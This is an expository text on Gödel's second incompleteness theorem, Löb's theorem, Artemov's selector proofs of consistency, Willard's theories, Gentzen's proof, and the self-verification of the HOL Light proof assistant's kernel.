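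A formula can also be true of exactly the right sentences and still fail a condition, and a theory can prove some non-standard consistency statements about itself that are built from such formulas. Solomon Feferman gave a more usable criterion in 1960. Suppose T is a consistent extension of PA, a Σ1 formula picks out its axioms, and one builds □ from this formula and an ordinary definition of derivability in first-order logic. Then T does not prove the resulting Con(T).

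Theories that fail one of these hypotheses include some that engineers use every day:

| Theory or rule set | Does this proof apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2, or any finite propositional rule set | no | contains no arithmetic |
| Natural numbers with addition only | no | has no multiplication |
| Real numbers with addition and multiplication | no | cannot define the whole numbers |
| All true sentences of arithmetic | no | no algorithm lists them |
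| Q | no | too weak to prove the conditions |
| PA | yes | meets all three hypotheses |
| ZFC | yes | one can translate PA into it |

Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that the theory of addition alone is complete, meaning that it proves or disproves every sentence in its language. He also proved that a program can decide which. Alfred Tarski proved the same for the real numbers and for Euclidean geometry. SMT solvers use procedures of this kind to handle inequalities between sums.

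### Why a program can still check access rules completely

Most rules about who may read or change which files are propositional, or become so once someone lists the users and files. A program can therefore test whether they are consistent by checking every assignment of truth values. Gödel's second theorem does not apply, because these rules contain no arithmetic and cannot express claims about their own derivations.

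The theorem does apply to the theory that justifies the check. A model shows that R1 and R2 are consistent because derivations preserve truth, which can be proved by induction on their length. PA can carry out this argument, as can considerably weaker theories, so PA proves that R1 and R2 are consistent, but it does not prove its own consistency. A proof that PA's induction axioms never lead to a contradiction has to go beyond PA, as Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof does.

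Gödel's second theorem would apply to a formal specification that included all the axioms of PA. It would only rule out proving the specification consistent from its own axioms, which would not make its consistency unknowable.

### A theory's proof of its own consistency is no evidence

An inconsistent theory T proves every sentence in its language, including Con(T). R1 to R4 are inconsistent, so their proof that the assistant keeps private records private was worthless. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, even if consistent theories could prove their own consistency, such a proof would give no reason to believe them, because inconsistent theories can produce one too.

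If T meets the hypotheses, a derivation of Con(T) in T shows that T is inconsistent. The steps above extend it to a derivation of G, and then to derivations of both □G and ¬□G.

The theorem therefore matters for what it implies about *other* theories. Hilbert hoped to prove the consistency of powerful theories such as set theory by elementary reasoning about symbols, which even a sceptic about infinite sets would accept. ZFC proves everything that PA does, so if PA proved Con(ZFC), ZFC would prove it too. But if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove Con(ZFC). So neither PA nor any weaker theory can supply the proof Hilbert wanted.

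Adding Con(T) to T as an axiom does not remove the limit. If T is sound, so is T + Con(T), which proves the consistency of T. But the new theory also meets the hypotheses of the second theorem, so it does not prove its own consistency. Adding that statement as a further axiom gives another theory with the same limit, and so on indefinitely.

### A consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency

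Let U be the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), which adds to PA the axiom that some number codes a derivation of ⊥ in PA. If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but U is still consistent. If U were inconsistent, PA would refute ¬Con(PA) and so prove Con(PA). By the second theorem, PA would then be inconsistent.

U also proves ¬Con(U). Its extra axiom is that some number codes a derivation of ⊥ from the axioms of PA. Every axiom of PA is an axiom of U, so U proves that ⊥ is derivable from its own axioms.

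No such derivation exists, and a search for one would run forever. For each number 0, 1, 2 and so on, U proves that the number does *not* code a derivation of ⊥ in PA, but it also proves that some number does. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. This is not an ordinary contradiction, because a derivation has finitely many steps and so can use only finitely many of the results about individual numbers.

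Since U is consistent, it has a model, by Gödel's completeness theorem. The model contains the natural numbers and further elements that come after all of them. One of these further elements satisfies the formula for "codes a derivation of ⊥", but it does not correspond to any finite list of steps, so nobody could write the derivation down.

A proof that a contradiction exists is therefore weaker evidence than the contradiction itself. Anyone can check a refutation of a rule set line by line, but a proof that one exists is only as reliable as the theory used to prove it. If that theory is sound, a search will eventually find the refutation, though perhaps not within any practical time. A theory that is consistent but unsound, like U, can prove that a refutation exists when none does.

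### Löb's theorem

G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent instead to its own provability, meaning that T proves H ↔ □H. There seems to be no way to tell, since H would be true if T proved it and false if T did not.

Löb showed that T does prove H. He first found an argument for Henkin's sentence alone, and the journal's referee, who turned out to be Henkin, suggested the general form. Under the same hypotheses as the second theorem, **if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.**

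The proof starts by constructing a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ), using the same method as for G. Each line is again a theorem of T:

1. L → (□L → φ) (construction of L)
2. □(L → (□L → φ)) (from 1, by D1)
3. □L → □(□L → φ) (from 2, by D2)
4. □L → (□□L → □φ) (from 3, by D2)
5. □L → □□L (D3)
6. □L → □φ (from 4 and 5)
7. □φ → φ (the assumption of the theorem)
8. □L → φ (from 6 and 7)
9. L (from 8, by the construction of L)
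10. □L (from 9, by D1)
11. φ (from 8 and 10)

The argument closely resembles Curry's derivation of an arbitrary sentence A from an expression Φ that is equal to Φ → A. Curry's argument showed that the systems it applied to were inconsistent. Löb's argument is harmless because L involves □L rather than L itself, and getting from provability back to truth requires line 7, which T proves only for some sentences φ. Löb also describes the ordinary-language version, "If this sentence is true, then so is A".

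Henkin's question now has an immediate answer. Since T proves H ↔ □H, it proves □H → H, and therefore H.

The second theorem follows by taking φ to be ⊥. Con(T) is ¬□⊥, which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. So if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥ and is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem can also be derived from the second theorem. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Then T + ¬φ is consistent. It proves ¬□φ, because it has ¬φ as an axiom and inherits □φ → φ from T. But ¬□φ states that T does not prove φ, which is equivalent to the consistency of T + ¬φ. So T + ¬φ is consistent and proves its own consistency, which contradicts the second theorem.

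### Why soundness is harder to certify than consistency

A reflection principle is a statement of the form □φ → φ, "if φ is provable in T, then φ". Such principles claim only that T's proofs are reliable, yet Löb's theorem implies that T proves the reflection principle for φ only when it already proves φ. In that case the principle is trivial, because a conditional is provable whenever its consequent is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* stresses that PA cannot prove the reflection principle for any sentence it does not already prove, even though everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true.

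Nobody knows whether PA proves Goldbach's conjecture. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the conditional "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" only if it also proves the conjecture itself. The same limit is an obstacle for an agent that wants to rely on another agent's proofs before seeing them.

Consistency is the case of reflection where φ is ⊥. Soundness requires every case, and no single sentence of T's language can express them all because, as Tarski showed, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. Within that language, one can only assert the reflection principles one by one.

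Even adding Con(T) as an axiom does not yield every instance of the reflection principle. Suppose that T + Con(T) proved the instance for ¬Con(T), namely □¬Con(T) → ¬Con(T). Since this theory has Con(T) as an axiom, it would also prove that T does not prove ¬Con(T). That is equivalent to the consistency of T + Con(T), so the theory would prove its own consistency. For a sound T such as PA, the second theorem rules this out.

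People who accept PA's axioms as true will accept all of its reflection principles, and so accept more than PA proves. Gödel made a similar point in a 1951 lecture. He argued that nobody can consistently claim to see with certainty that a well-defined system of axioms is correct and also that it contains all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and their consistency does not follow from the axioms themselves.

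Consistency alone does guarantee the truth of one important class of theorems. Suppose that a consistent theory contains Q, describes a program correctly, and proves a Π1 sentence such as "this program never deletes a held record". If the sentence were false, the program would delete a held record after some finite number of steps, and the theory could prove this by calculation. The theory would then be inconsistent, so the sentence must be true. Smith proves the general result on which this argument depends.

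The guarantee does not extend to Σ1 sentences, such as "this program eventually halts". U proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually find one and halt. If PA is consistent, then U is consistent too, but the program runs forever.

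## What a system can prove about its own consistency

Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent theory T that meets the theorem's hypotheses cannot prove the sentence Con(T). Logicians have tried three approaches that the theorem does not rule out: finding a weaker theory that proves its own consistency, proving a different sentence that resembles Con(T), and giving a collection of proofs that each cover part of the claim. Since 2019 Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, has argued that PA can prove its own consistency, and that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem is therefore wrong.

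Suppose a verifier approves a program only after finding a derivation in T of "this program never deletes a held record". If T is consistent, contains Q and describes the program correctly, the claim is true. The verifier's users would therefore want a certificate that T is consistent, preferably one that doesn't require them to trust anything beyond T.

### Other sentences about consistency

The crudest way around the theorem is to redefine provability. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives an example in which a sentence counts as provable if T proves it and it is not 0 = 1. If T is consistent, this definition covers the same sentences as the usual one, and even a very weak theory proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in the new sense. But the new predicate fails D2, the condition that any sentence that follows from provable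 sentences by modus ponens is also provable. T cannot disprove that "0 = 0" and "if 0 = 0, then 0 = 1" are both provable in the new sense, although 0 = 1 never is.

Rosser found a subtler definition in 1936. A derivation of φ is a Rosser proof if no derivation with a smaller code proves ¬φ, and T is Rosser consistent if 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof. If T is consistent, even Q proves that T is Rosser consistent. Let *k* be the code of some derivation of 0 ≠ 1 in T. A Rosser proof of 0 = 1 would need a code below *k*, which leaves finitely many candidates that Q can rule out one at a time.

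The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out in a message that the same proof works for many inconsistent theories, and Artemov (2019) replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*. The proof only requires that T have a derivation of 0 ≠ 1 with a smaller code than any derivation of 0 = 1. Since 0 ≠ 1 follows almost immediately from the axioms of arithmetic, the proof works even for a theory whose shortest contradiction fills a thousand pages. A certificate of Rosser consistency therefore gives the verifier's users almost no information.

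Feferman's example, from 1960, keeps the ordinary definition of a derivation and changes the description of the axioms. A *cautious axiom* is an axiom of PA that forms a consistent set with all the axioms before it on a fixed list. If PA is consistent, the cautious axioms are exactly the axioms of PA. PA proves that no contradiction follows from the cautious axioms, because if one did, the axiom used that comes latest on the list would form an inconsistent set with those before it, and so would not be cautious. Feferman's criterion for the second theorem does not cover this case because the new description of the axioms is not a Σ1 formula. But users can confirm that the cautious axioms include all of PA's axioms only by first establishing that PA is consistent, which is what they wanted to know.

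### Theories in which numbers cannot grow too fast

From 1993, the computer scientist Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency in a more ordinary sense. Their basic operations include subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication, and none of them produces a number larger than its largest input. Such a theory can express "*x* times *y* is *z*" using division, but it doesn't prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

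Willard's theories prove their own consistency in one line, because the consistency statement is an axiom. Willard used Gödel's method of constructing self-referential sentences to add a sentence equivalent to "no derivation from the axioms above, together with this sentence, ends in 0 = 1". Adding such a sentence to PA would produce a theory that proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent, by the second theorem. Willard proved, using ordinary mathematics, that his theories remain consistent when the sentence is added.

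Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. Doubling the number 2 ten times gives 2,048, but squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. With multiplication, short derivations can refer to numbers large enough to code much longer derivations, and the proof of the second theorem relies on such codes.

The exact limit depends on what counts as a derivation. Some of Willard's theories prove that any two numbers have a sum, but they prove their own consistency only for semantic tableaux, a method of derivation that splits into cases and has no modus ponens. Robert Solovay, building on work by Pudlak, showed that a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency for ordinary derivations cannot prove even that every number has a successor.

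Willard showed how to build one of these theories that still proves every Π1 theorem of PA, restated in terms of the new operations. A verifier could therefore approve many safety claims in such a theory and use the theory's consistency as a premise. But the theory could not prove in general that a table with *x* rows and *y* columns has some number of cells. Users would also have to trust Willard's argument that the theory is consistent, because a badly designed theory could contain the same kind of axiom and be inconsistent.

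### Finite fragments and derivations of limited length

PA can prove the consistency of any finite list of its own axioms, a result Andrzej Mostowski published in 1952. The proof relies on partial truth predicates, which are also central to Artemov's argument.

By Tarski's theorem, PA cannot define truth for all of its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences of limited complexity. A Σn sentence has *n* alternating groups of "there is" and "for every", starting with "there is", followed by a part that a machine can check. For each *n*, a formula Trₙ defines truth for Σn sentences. For *n* = 0, truth can be calculated. Trₙ₊₁ holds for "there is an *x* such that ψ(x)" if, for some number *k*, Trₙ does not hold for ¬ψ(k). PA proves Trₙ(φ) ↔ φ for every Σn sentence φ. Each formula is more complex than the one before, so no single formula covers every *n*.

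To prove that a finite list of axioms is consistent, PA first proves that any derivation of a contradiction from the list can be rewritten so that its formulas are no more complex than the axioms. A single truth predicate, Trₙ, then applies to every line. The axioms on the list are true according to Trₙ, the rules of inference preserve this, and 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ, so 0 = 1 cannot be derived from the list.

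Every derivation in PA uses finitely many axioms, and PA proves each finite set of its axioms consistent. It follows that PA is consistent, but PA cannot complete this argument itself. PA proves "for every *n*, PA proves that its first *n* axioms are consistent", but not "for every *n*, the first *n* axioms of PA are consistent", which would imply Con(PA). Getting from the first statement to the second requires a reflection principle, and Löb's theorem limits which reflection principles PA can prove.

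A verifier that uses a fixed finite part of PA can get a proper consistency certificate from PA, but not from the part it uses. To rely on that certificate, its users have to trust induction for more complex formulas than the verifier needs.

Another option is to limit the length of the derivations. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no derivation of a contradiction in T has *n* symbols or fewer. T could prove this for a given *n* by checking every string of up to *n* symbols, but that is infeasible in practice. In 1986 Pudlak found far shorter proofs. According to Grobner, his results imply that PA and ZF, the standard set theory without the axiom of choice, prove these statements about themselves with proofs of length polynomial in *n*. Friedman and Pudlak also showed that the length of such proofs must grow at least as fast as some fixed positive power of *n*.

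Such a statement is useful to the verifier's users if it is true. If a program that T proves safe deleted a held record at step 5,000, T would contain a derivation of a contradiction. If Con(T, n) holds for an *n* greater than the length of that derivation, the program cannot fail that early. But the short proof of Con(T, n) is a derivation in T, so someone who doubts T has no more reason to believe Con(T, n) than any other theorem of T. Checking all the strings would settle the matter without relying on T, but there are too many to check.

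### Artemov's argument that consistency is a schema

Artemov accepts Gödel's mathematics but denies that Con(PA) expresses what Hilbert meant by the consistency of PA. Hilbert's claim was about finite derivations, each of which has an ordinary number 0, 1, 2, … as its code. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov represents the claim by an infinite series of sentences, or schema:

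¬Prf(0, ⊥), ¬Prf(1, ⊥), ¬Prf(2, ⊥), …

Con(PA) combines the series into one sentence, ∀x ¬Prf(x, ⊥). Some models of PA, including those of PA + ¬Con(PA), contain non-standard elements after all the ordinary numbers. Every sentence in the series holds in these models, but Con(PA) can be false because "for every *x*" also covers the non-standard elements. Artemov (2025) concludes in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency. Adding the series to PA as axioms gives no new theorems, whereas adding Con(PA) does.

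What would it mean to prove a schema? Proving each sentence separately is not enough, Artemov argues, because PA must also establish that all the proofs exist. He therefore requires a selector proof, which has two parts:

- a **selector**, a computable function *s* that gives a proof s(n) of the *n*th sentence;
- a **verifier**, a single proof in PA that *s* always succeeds.

(This verifier is a derivation, not a program of the kind that approves software.) For the consistency schema, PA has to prove

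∀x Prf(s(x), ¬Prf(x, ⊥)),

that is, "for every *x*, s(x) is a proof that *x* does not code a derivation of ⊥".

Mathematicians already accept proofs of this kind. Complete induction is the principle that every number has a property if each number has it whenever all smaller numbers do. PA cannot state it for all properties in one sentence, so the textbook proof is a recipe that derives each instance from ordinary induction. Nobody objects that this proves only the instances. Artemov asks why consistency should be treated differently.

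### How Artemov's selector works

Given a derivation D in PA, the selector writes a proof that D does not contain 0 = 1. It follows these steps:

1. Join all the formulas in D with "and", and find an *n* large enough for Trₙ to cover the result.
2. Write a proof that if this conjunction holds, then it is true according to Trₙ.
3. Write a proof of the conjunction. This is easy, because D already contains a derivation of each of its lines.
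4. Combine steps 2 and 3 to conclude that the conjunction is true according to Trₙ.
5. Write a proof that 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ.
6. Conclude from steps 4 and 5 that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

A more complex derivation gets a larger *n*. Artemov (2020) explains in *The Provability of Consistency* that Gödel's theorem rules out a single invariant for all derivations but does not rule out a separate one for each.

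Heck at first objected, in *Provability of Consistency* (2019), that the argument needs a truth predicate with a variable *n*, which PA does not have. But the selector only has to construct the formula Trₙ for a given *n*, and PA can prove general facts about how to construct formulas. Heck soon accepted that PA proves the required statement about the selector, and turned to whether that statement amounts to consistency.

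### A trivial selector for any theory

A much simpler selector satisfies the same formal condition. Given a number *x*, it checks whether *x* codes a derivation of a contradiction in T.

- If *x* does not, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this.
- If *x* does, the selector extends that derivation, by explosion, to a proof that *x* does *not* code one.

In both cases the output is a correct derivation in T of the required sentence. T can prove this without proving which case applies. Grobner proves that the construction works for every theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise.

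One such theory is U, or PA + ¬Con(PA), which proves its own inconsistency. It therefore proves both of the following:

- Some number codes a derivation of a contradiction in U.
- For every number, U proves that the number does not code such a derivation.

These do not contradict each other, because U cannot infer that a sentence is true from the fact that U proves it. But they show that the formal condition requires little. The trivial selector works even for PA with the added axiom 0 = 1, which is inconsistent. In the exchange with Artemov, Heck gives this example for a closely related condition, that T proves each sentence in the series. Heck also shows that a weak fragment of PA can prove that this related condition holds for every theory that contains Q.

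Artemov agrees that the trivial selector is not a proof of consistency. In 2024 he called its output for a contradictory derivation a fake proof, and *Provability of Consistency* (2026) sets out two requirements. An informal mathematical proof must first show that no derivation ends in a contradiction. The formal selector proof then certifies that the informal one used only the means of PA. The selector based on truth predicates has such an informal proof behind it, but the trivial selector does not.

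Artemov adds that his opponents rely on a similar judgement. PA proves Rosser's sentence but not Con(PA), and logicians conclude that PA cannot prove its own consistency because they judge that only Con(PA) properly expresses it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the formalism alone settles the question. But logicians can use conditions such as D1 to D3 and Feferman's criterion to reject Rosser's sentence without deciding whether T is consistent, while Artemov's judgement is harder to separate from that question.

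The selector based on truth predicates does not separate good theories from bad ones either. Artemov extends it to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, and U is one of these. His six steps also work for PA + (0 = 1). If D is the single line 0 = 1, step 3 proves that line from the new axiom, step 5 proves that it is not true according to Trₙ, and step 6 still follows. The output is a correct derivation of a false sentence. The table assumes that everything PA proves is true.

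| | PA | PA + ¬Con(PA) | PA + (0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the theory consistent? | yes | yes | no |
| Does the trivial selector meet the formal condition? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does the selector based on truth predicates meet it? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does the theory prove its own Con sentence? | no | no | yes |

So only the informal proof can distinguish the columns, and it does so through the claim that every axiom in the derivation is true. This claim holds for PA but fails for ¬Con(PA) and 0 = 1. Someone who accepts it for a theory's axioms already has a simple reason to believe the theory consistent, since true axioms do not lead to contradictions. Artemov's construction also shows that, for any particular derivation in PA, this argument needs only PA's own principles.

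### What a selector proof is equivalent to

Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, takes no side in the dispute but gives an exact account of what selectors can do. Let F(x) be a property that a machine can check for any given number. Then T has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), … exactly when T proves

Con(T) → ∀x F(x).

One direction is a short argument in T. Suppose a selector gives a proof of every instance but F fails for some number. T could then refute that instance by calculation, and would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, F holds for every number. The other direction uses a selector like the trivial one, which checks F(x) by calculation. If F(x) fails, T must be inconsistent and so proves F(x) anyway.

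Now let F(x) be "*x* does not code a derivation of a contradiction in V", for some theory V. Then T has a selector proof of V's consistency exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then V is consistent". Gadsby credits this result to Aleksandar Ignjatović. If V is T itself, the condition is that T proves "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". Every theory proves this tautology, so every theory has a selector proof of its own consistency. This is the most serious difficulty for Artemov's interpretation. Artemov can answer that his selector comes with an informal justification that the tautology lacks, but then the formal part of his result carries no information about whether T is consistent.

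The equivalence also explains a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found independently in 2019. PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), or of any theory that contains PA + Con(PA). Such a proof would let PA prove that if PA is consistent, then so is PA + Con(PA). PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by the second theorem. Artemov cites this limit to show that selector proofs do not make every true Π1 claim provable.

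PA has selector proofs of consistency for some theories stronger than itself. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov obtained such proofs for PA with added "slow consistency" statements, which are weaker than Con(PA), and used them to show that these theories are consistent if PA is. Selectors are thus useful for proving relative consistency, whether or not one accepts the philosophical claim. Gadsby also shows that nesting selectors does not help. If PA has a selector for proofs that another selector's outputs are correct, then a single selector is enough.

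### Compact and non-compact proofs

Gödel's theorem still rules out many selector proofs of consistency. A selector proof is compact if PA proves that a fixed finite list of its axioms is enough for all the proofs the selector produces. Gadsby shows that whenever a schema F(0), F(1), F(2), … has a compact selector proof, PA also proves the single sentence ∀x F(x). This is because, for each formula F and each finite list of its axioms, PA proves that F(x) is true whenever it follows from that list. A compact selector proof of the consistency schema would therefore give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

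Artemov's selector is non-compact because longer derivations can contain more complex formulas, so it needs truth predicates with ever larger *n* and induction for ever more complex formulas. The logician Lev Beklemishev asked which consistency proofs the second theorem excludes. In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) uses this distinction to answer that the theorem excludes the compact ones.

Goodstein's theorem follows the same pattern as consistency. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also written in powers of 2, and so on. Each step raises the base by 1 and then subtracts 1 from the result, so every 2 becomes a 3 in the first step, every 3 becomes a 4 in the second, and so on. Every such sequence eventually reaches 0, though the early terms usually grow enormously. PA proves this for each starting number but cannot prove the single sentence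 that covers all starting numbers. Gadsby lists this schema among those that have selector proofs, and its selector also needs unlimited access to induction.

Grobner extends the non-compact construction to ZF and to every stronger theory in its language whose axioms a program can recognise. His selector finds the axioms that a given derivation uses and constructs a proof in ZF that these axioms are consistent. He then infers that the derivation does not end in a contradiction. Grobner interprets the result more cautiously than Artemov does. He describes selector proofs as a level between proving the instances one by one and proving Con(T), and says that they do not challenge Gödel's theorem.

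### The dispute over what Artemov proved

The critics who replied to Artemov on a foundations of mathematics mailing list in 2019 mostly accepted his mathematics but rejected his description of it. Artemov told Heck that he too had rejected the weak condition Heck had analysed. Heck (2019) answered in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that Artemov's informal argument is just an informal proof of that condition. Chow (2019), who had not worked through the construction, wrote in *Forward* that he thought such results had long been known. He compared the argument with an earlier attempt to save Hilbert's programme by the philosopher Michael Detlefsen, whose attempt relied heavily on Rosser's predicates.

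Another message in the discussion, *Provability of Consistency*, argues that if Hilbert may use schematic proofs, he must prove that the system with schematic proofs is consistent, not only that PA is. Artemov's later work partly answers this. Selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so a contradiction in the larger system would already be a contradiction in PA.

The appeal to non-standard numbers is less convincing. Artemov acknowledges that among the ordinary natural numbers, Con(PA) and the schema are either both true or both false. The same problem arises for the sentence that states Goldbach's conjecture, because in a non-standard model "every even number" includes non-standard ones. Mathematicians still think the sentence states the conjecture correctly, because they interpret it as a claim about the ordinary numbers, and they accept that PA may be too weak to prove it. Interpreted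 the same way, Con(PA) asserts exactly that PA is consistent.

Freund held that Hilbert's programme was less about consistency than about showing that a theory's Π1 theorems are true. Artemov (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, replied that this describes the programme as people reformulated it after Gödel. Whoever is right about the history, the verifier's users want its Π1 theorems to be true.

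### What the users of a verifier would gain

When PA proves a Π1 sentence ∀x Q(x), the conclusion that Q(n) is true for each number *n* depends on PA being consistent. Artemov argues that verification no longer needs this as an additional assumption, because PA now proves its own consistency.

Suppose that, as the users fear, PA proves the program safe but the program deletes a held record at step *n*. PA then proves both Q(n) and ¬Q(n), and the two proofs combine into a derivation D of a contradiction. Applied to D, the selector returns a PA proof that D is not a derivation of a contradiction, which anyone can see is false by reading the last line of D. The selector proof therefore cannot rule out the failure. To rule it out, the users would have to know that what PA proves about D is true, which is the assurance they were looking for.

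They also gain nothing from the selector's output for a single derivation they already have. They can look at whether the derivation's last line is a contradiction, which takes far less time than checking a proof about truth predicates.

Users who accept PA's axioms as true can see from the informal argument that they need no principle beyond PA, and so no series of ever stronger theories, to explain why any given derivation is free of contradiction. Artemov writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts T. Users who do not yet trust T have no more reason to trust the selector proof than any other theorem of T.

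## Proving a system consistent from a stronger one

Someone who doubts that a theory T is consistent can look for a relative consistency proof, which shows that T is consistent if a different theory S is. Any reason to believe that S is consistent is then also a reason to believe that T is.

### Translating one theory into another

Rules V1 to V3, about actions that later actions review, are a simple example. If we replace actions with natural numbers and "later" with "greater", and let *n* + 1 review *n*, the rules become three sentences of arithmetic that PA proves. The rules of inference don't depend on what the words mean, so this translation turns any derivation from V1 to V3 into a derivation in PA. Anyone who derived a contradiction from V1 to V3 could therefore convert it, line by line, into a contradiction in PA.

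S does not have to be stronger than T. In 1933 Gödel translated PA into arithmetic without the law of excluded middle. His translation replaces "A or B" with "A and B are not both false", and "some number has the property" with "not every number lacks it". It turns every derivation in PA into a derivation in the restricted theory and leaves 0 = 1 unchanged, so if PA is inconsistent, the restricted theory is too.

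Such translations are mechanical, and PA can prove the conditional "if S is consistent, then T is consistent". Proving Con(T) without assuming that S is consistent takes more than a translation. ZFC can prove Con(PA) outright. In ZFC, one can construct the set of natural numbers, define what it means for a sentence of PA to be true of that set, and show that the axioms are true and that derivations preserve truth. This argument cannot be carried out in PA because PA cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. But ZFC assumes far more than PA does, so the proof is unlikely to reassure anyone who doubts PA.

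### Gentzen's proof for Peano arithmetic

Gentzen's proof assumes much less. It measures derivations with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal is ω, and sums and powers give larger ones, such as ω² + 3 and ω^ω. ε0 is the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on. Each ordinal below ε0 has a finite expression, and a program can compute which of two expressions stands for the larger ordinal.

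Gentzen published the proof in 1936 and a revised version in 1938. In outline, the later version works like this:

1. Suppose that PA has a derivation of 0 = 1. Assign it an ordinal below ε0, calculated from the complexity of its formulas and its uses of induction.
2. Replace part of the derivation with something more direct. If it uses induction to prove a property of the number 5, for example, go from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on up to 5. If it proves a statement about every number only to apply it to one, prove that one case.
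3. The new derivation also ends in 0 = 1, but it has a smaller ordinal. Some such replacement is always possible, because a derivation that only calculates with particular numbers cannot reach 0 = 1.
4. Repeating the process would give an endless descending sequence of ordinals below ε0. There is no such sequence, so PA has no derivation of 0 = 1.

The replacements can make a derivation much longer, so its length would not work as a measure. Ordinals work because going from ω to any finite number, however large, is a step down.

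The first three steps need only elementary calculations with finite expressions, which primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA, can carry out. The fourth step adds one assumption, induction up to ε0 for properties that a program can check. That is, if such a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal below ε0. PA proves this principle up to each particular tower of ωs but not up to ε0, because if it did, it would also prove Con(PA).

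Primitive recursive arithmetic with this added principle proves Con(PA), but it does not prove everything that PA does, because it lacks ordinary induction for more complex formulas. So a theory that proves PA consistent must go beyond PA in some respect, but it doesn't have to contain PA. This makes Gentzen's proof useful to someone who doubts induction for complex formulas but finds it evident that the ordinals below ε0 cannot descend forever.

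### Adding consistency as an axiom

The simplest theory that proves Con(T) is T + Con(T). The proof is one line long because its conclusion is an axiom, but it gives no reason to believe that axiom. It also replaces the question of whether T is consistent with the question of whether T + Con(T) is.

The extra axiom can even make a consistent theory inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then so is the theory U = PA + ¬Con(PA), which means Con(U) is true. But U proves its own inconsistency, so U + Con(U) is inconsistent.

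In 1939 Turing studied what happens when one keeps adding such axioms beyond every finite stage, and showed that every true Π1 sentence becomes provable at stage ω + 1. But the result depends on choosing a special program for each sentence to list the axioms, and one has to know that the sentence is true to know that the program lists the right ones.

### HOL Light's proof about its own kernel

Proof assistants raise the same problem in practice, because each is a program that implements a logic. HOL Light implements higher-order logic, whose rules can refer to every function or property as well as every object. Only a small part of the program, the kernel, can create theorems. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison set out to verify this kernel, about 400 lines of OCaml code, using HOL Light itself.

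Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof in HOL that HOL is consistent, so Harrison proved two related results instead. He proved both by building a model in which each type of object is a set.

- **Full HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.** That axiom provides an infinite type of basic objects, called individuals. Without it, a single individual is enough. There are two truth values, and the functions between two finite types are finite in number. Every type is therefore finite, and all of them fit inside one infinite set, which full HOL has.
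- **HOL with an extra axiom proves that full HOL is consistent.** If there are infinitely many individuals, the properties of individuals form a larger infinite type, the properties of those properties a larger one still, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any set is big enough to hold all these types, so the new axiom states that one is. Standard set theory proves that such a set exists.

The first result covers the mistakes that worried Harrison most, although it sounds too weak to be useful. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming variables, and these bugs produce a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. Suppose a function ignores its argument *x*, a truth value, and always returns the value of another variable that is also called *x* but has an unspecified type. If a user sets that type to "truth value" and the program does not rename either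 variable, the two become the same variable, and the function returns its argument instead. The proof shows that HOL Light's method of renaming prevents this.

A bug in HOL Light could have let an invalid proof through here too. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would appear in this particular proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but very different code.

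The proof left out the rules for defining new constants and types, which can also introduce errors. Early versions of HOL let a definition depend on a type that the new constant did not mention. A user could define *c* as "the type α has only one element", where α stands for any type. Then *c* is true if α has one element and false if α is the type of truth values, which is a contradiction. Harrison also transcribed the OCaml code into logic by hand, and his model ignored some features of the language. For example, OCaml programs could modify strings, a known weakness in the protection around the kernel.

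### From the rules of HOL to machine code

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues filled several of these gaps. Working in HOL4, a related proof assistant, they proved that each inference rule leads from valid statements to valid statements. They also proved that each definition preserves the existence of a model, so the definition of *c* above would fail.

They also replaced Harrison's extra axiom with an explicit condition, so the logic of HOL4 remains unchanged. Their consistency theorem for full HOL has the form "if there is a universe of sets that satisfies Zermelo's axioms, including infinity, then …".

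Kumar and colleagues then connected the logic to a program. They wrote the kernel as functions in HOL, closely following HOL Light's code, and proved that these functions obey the inference rules. An automatic tool translated the functions into CakeML, a programming language with a formal definition, and produced a proof that the translation is correct.

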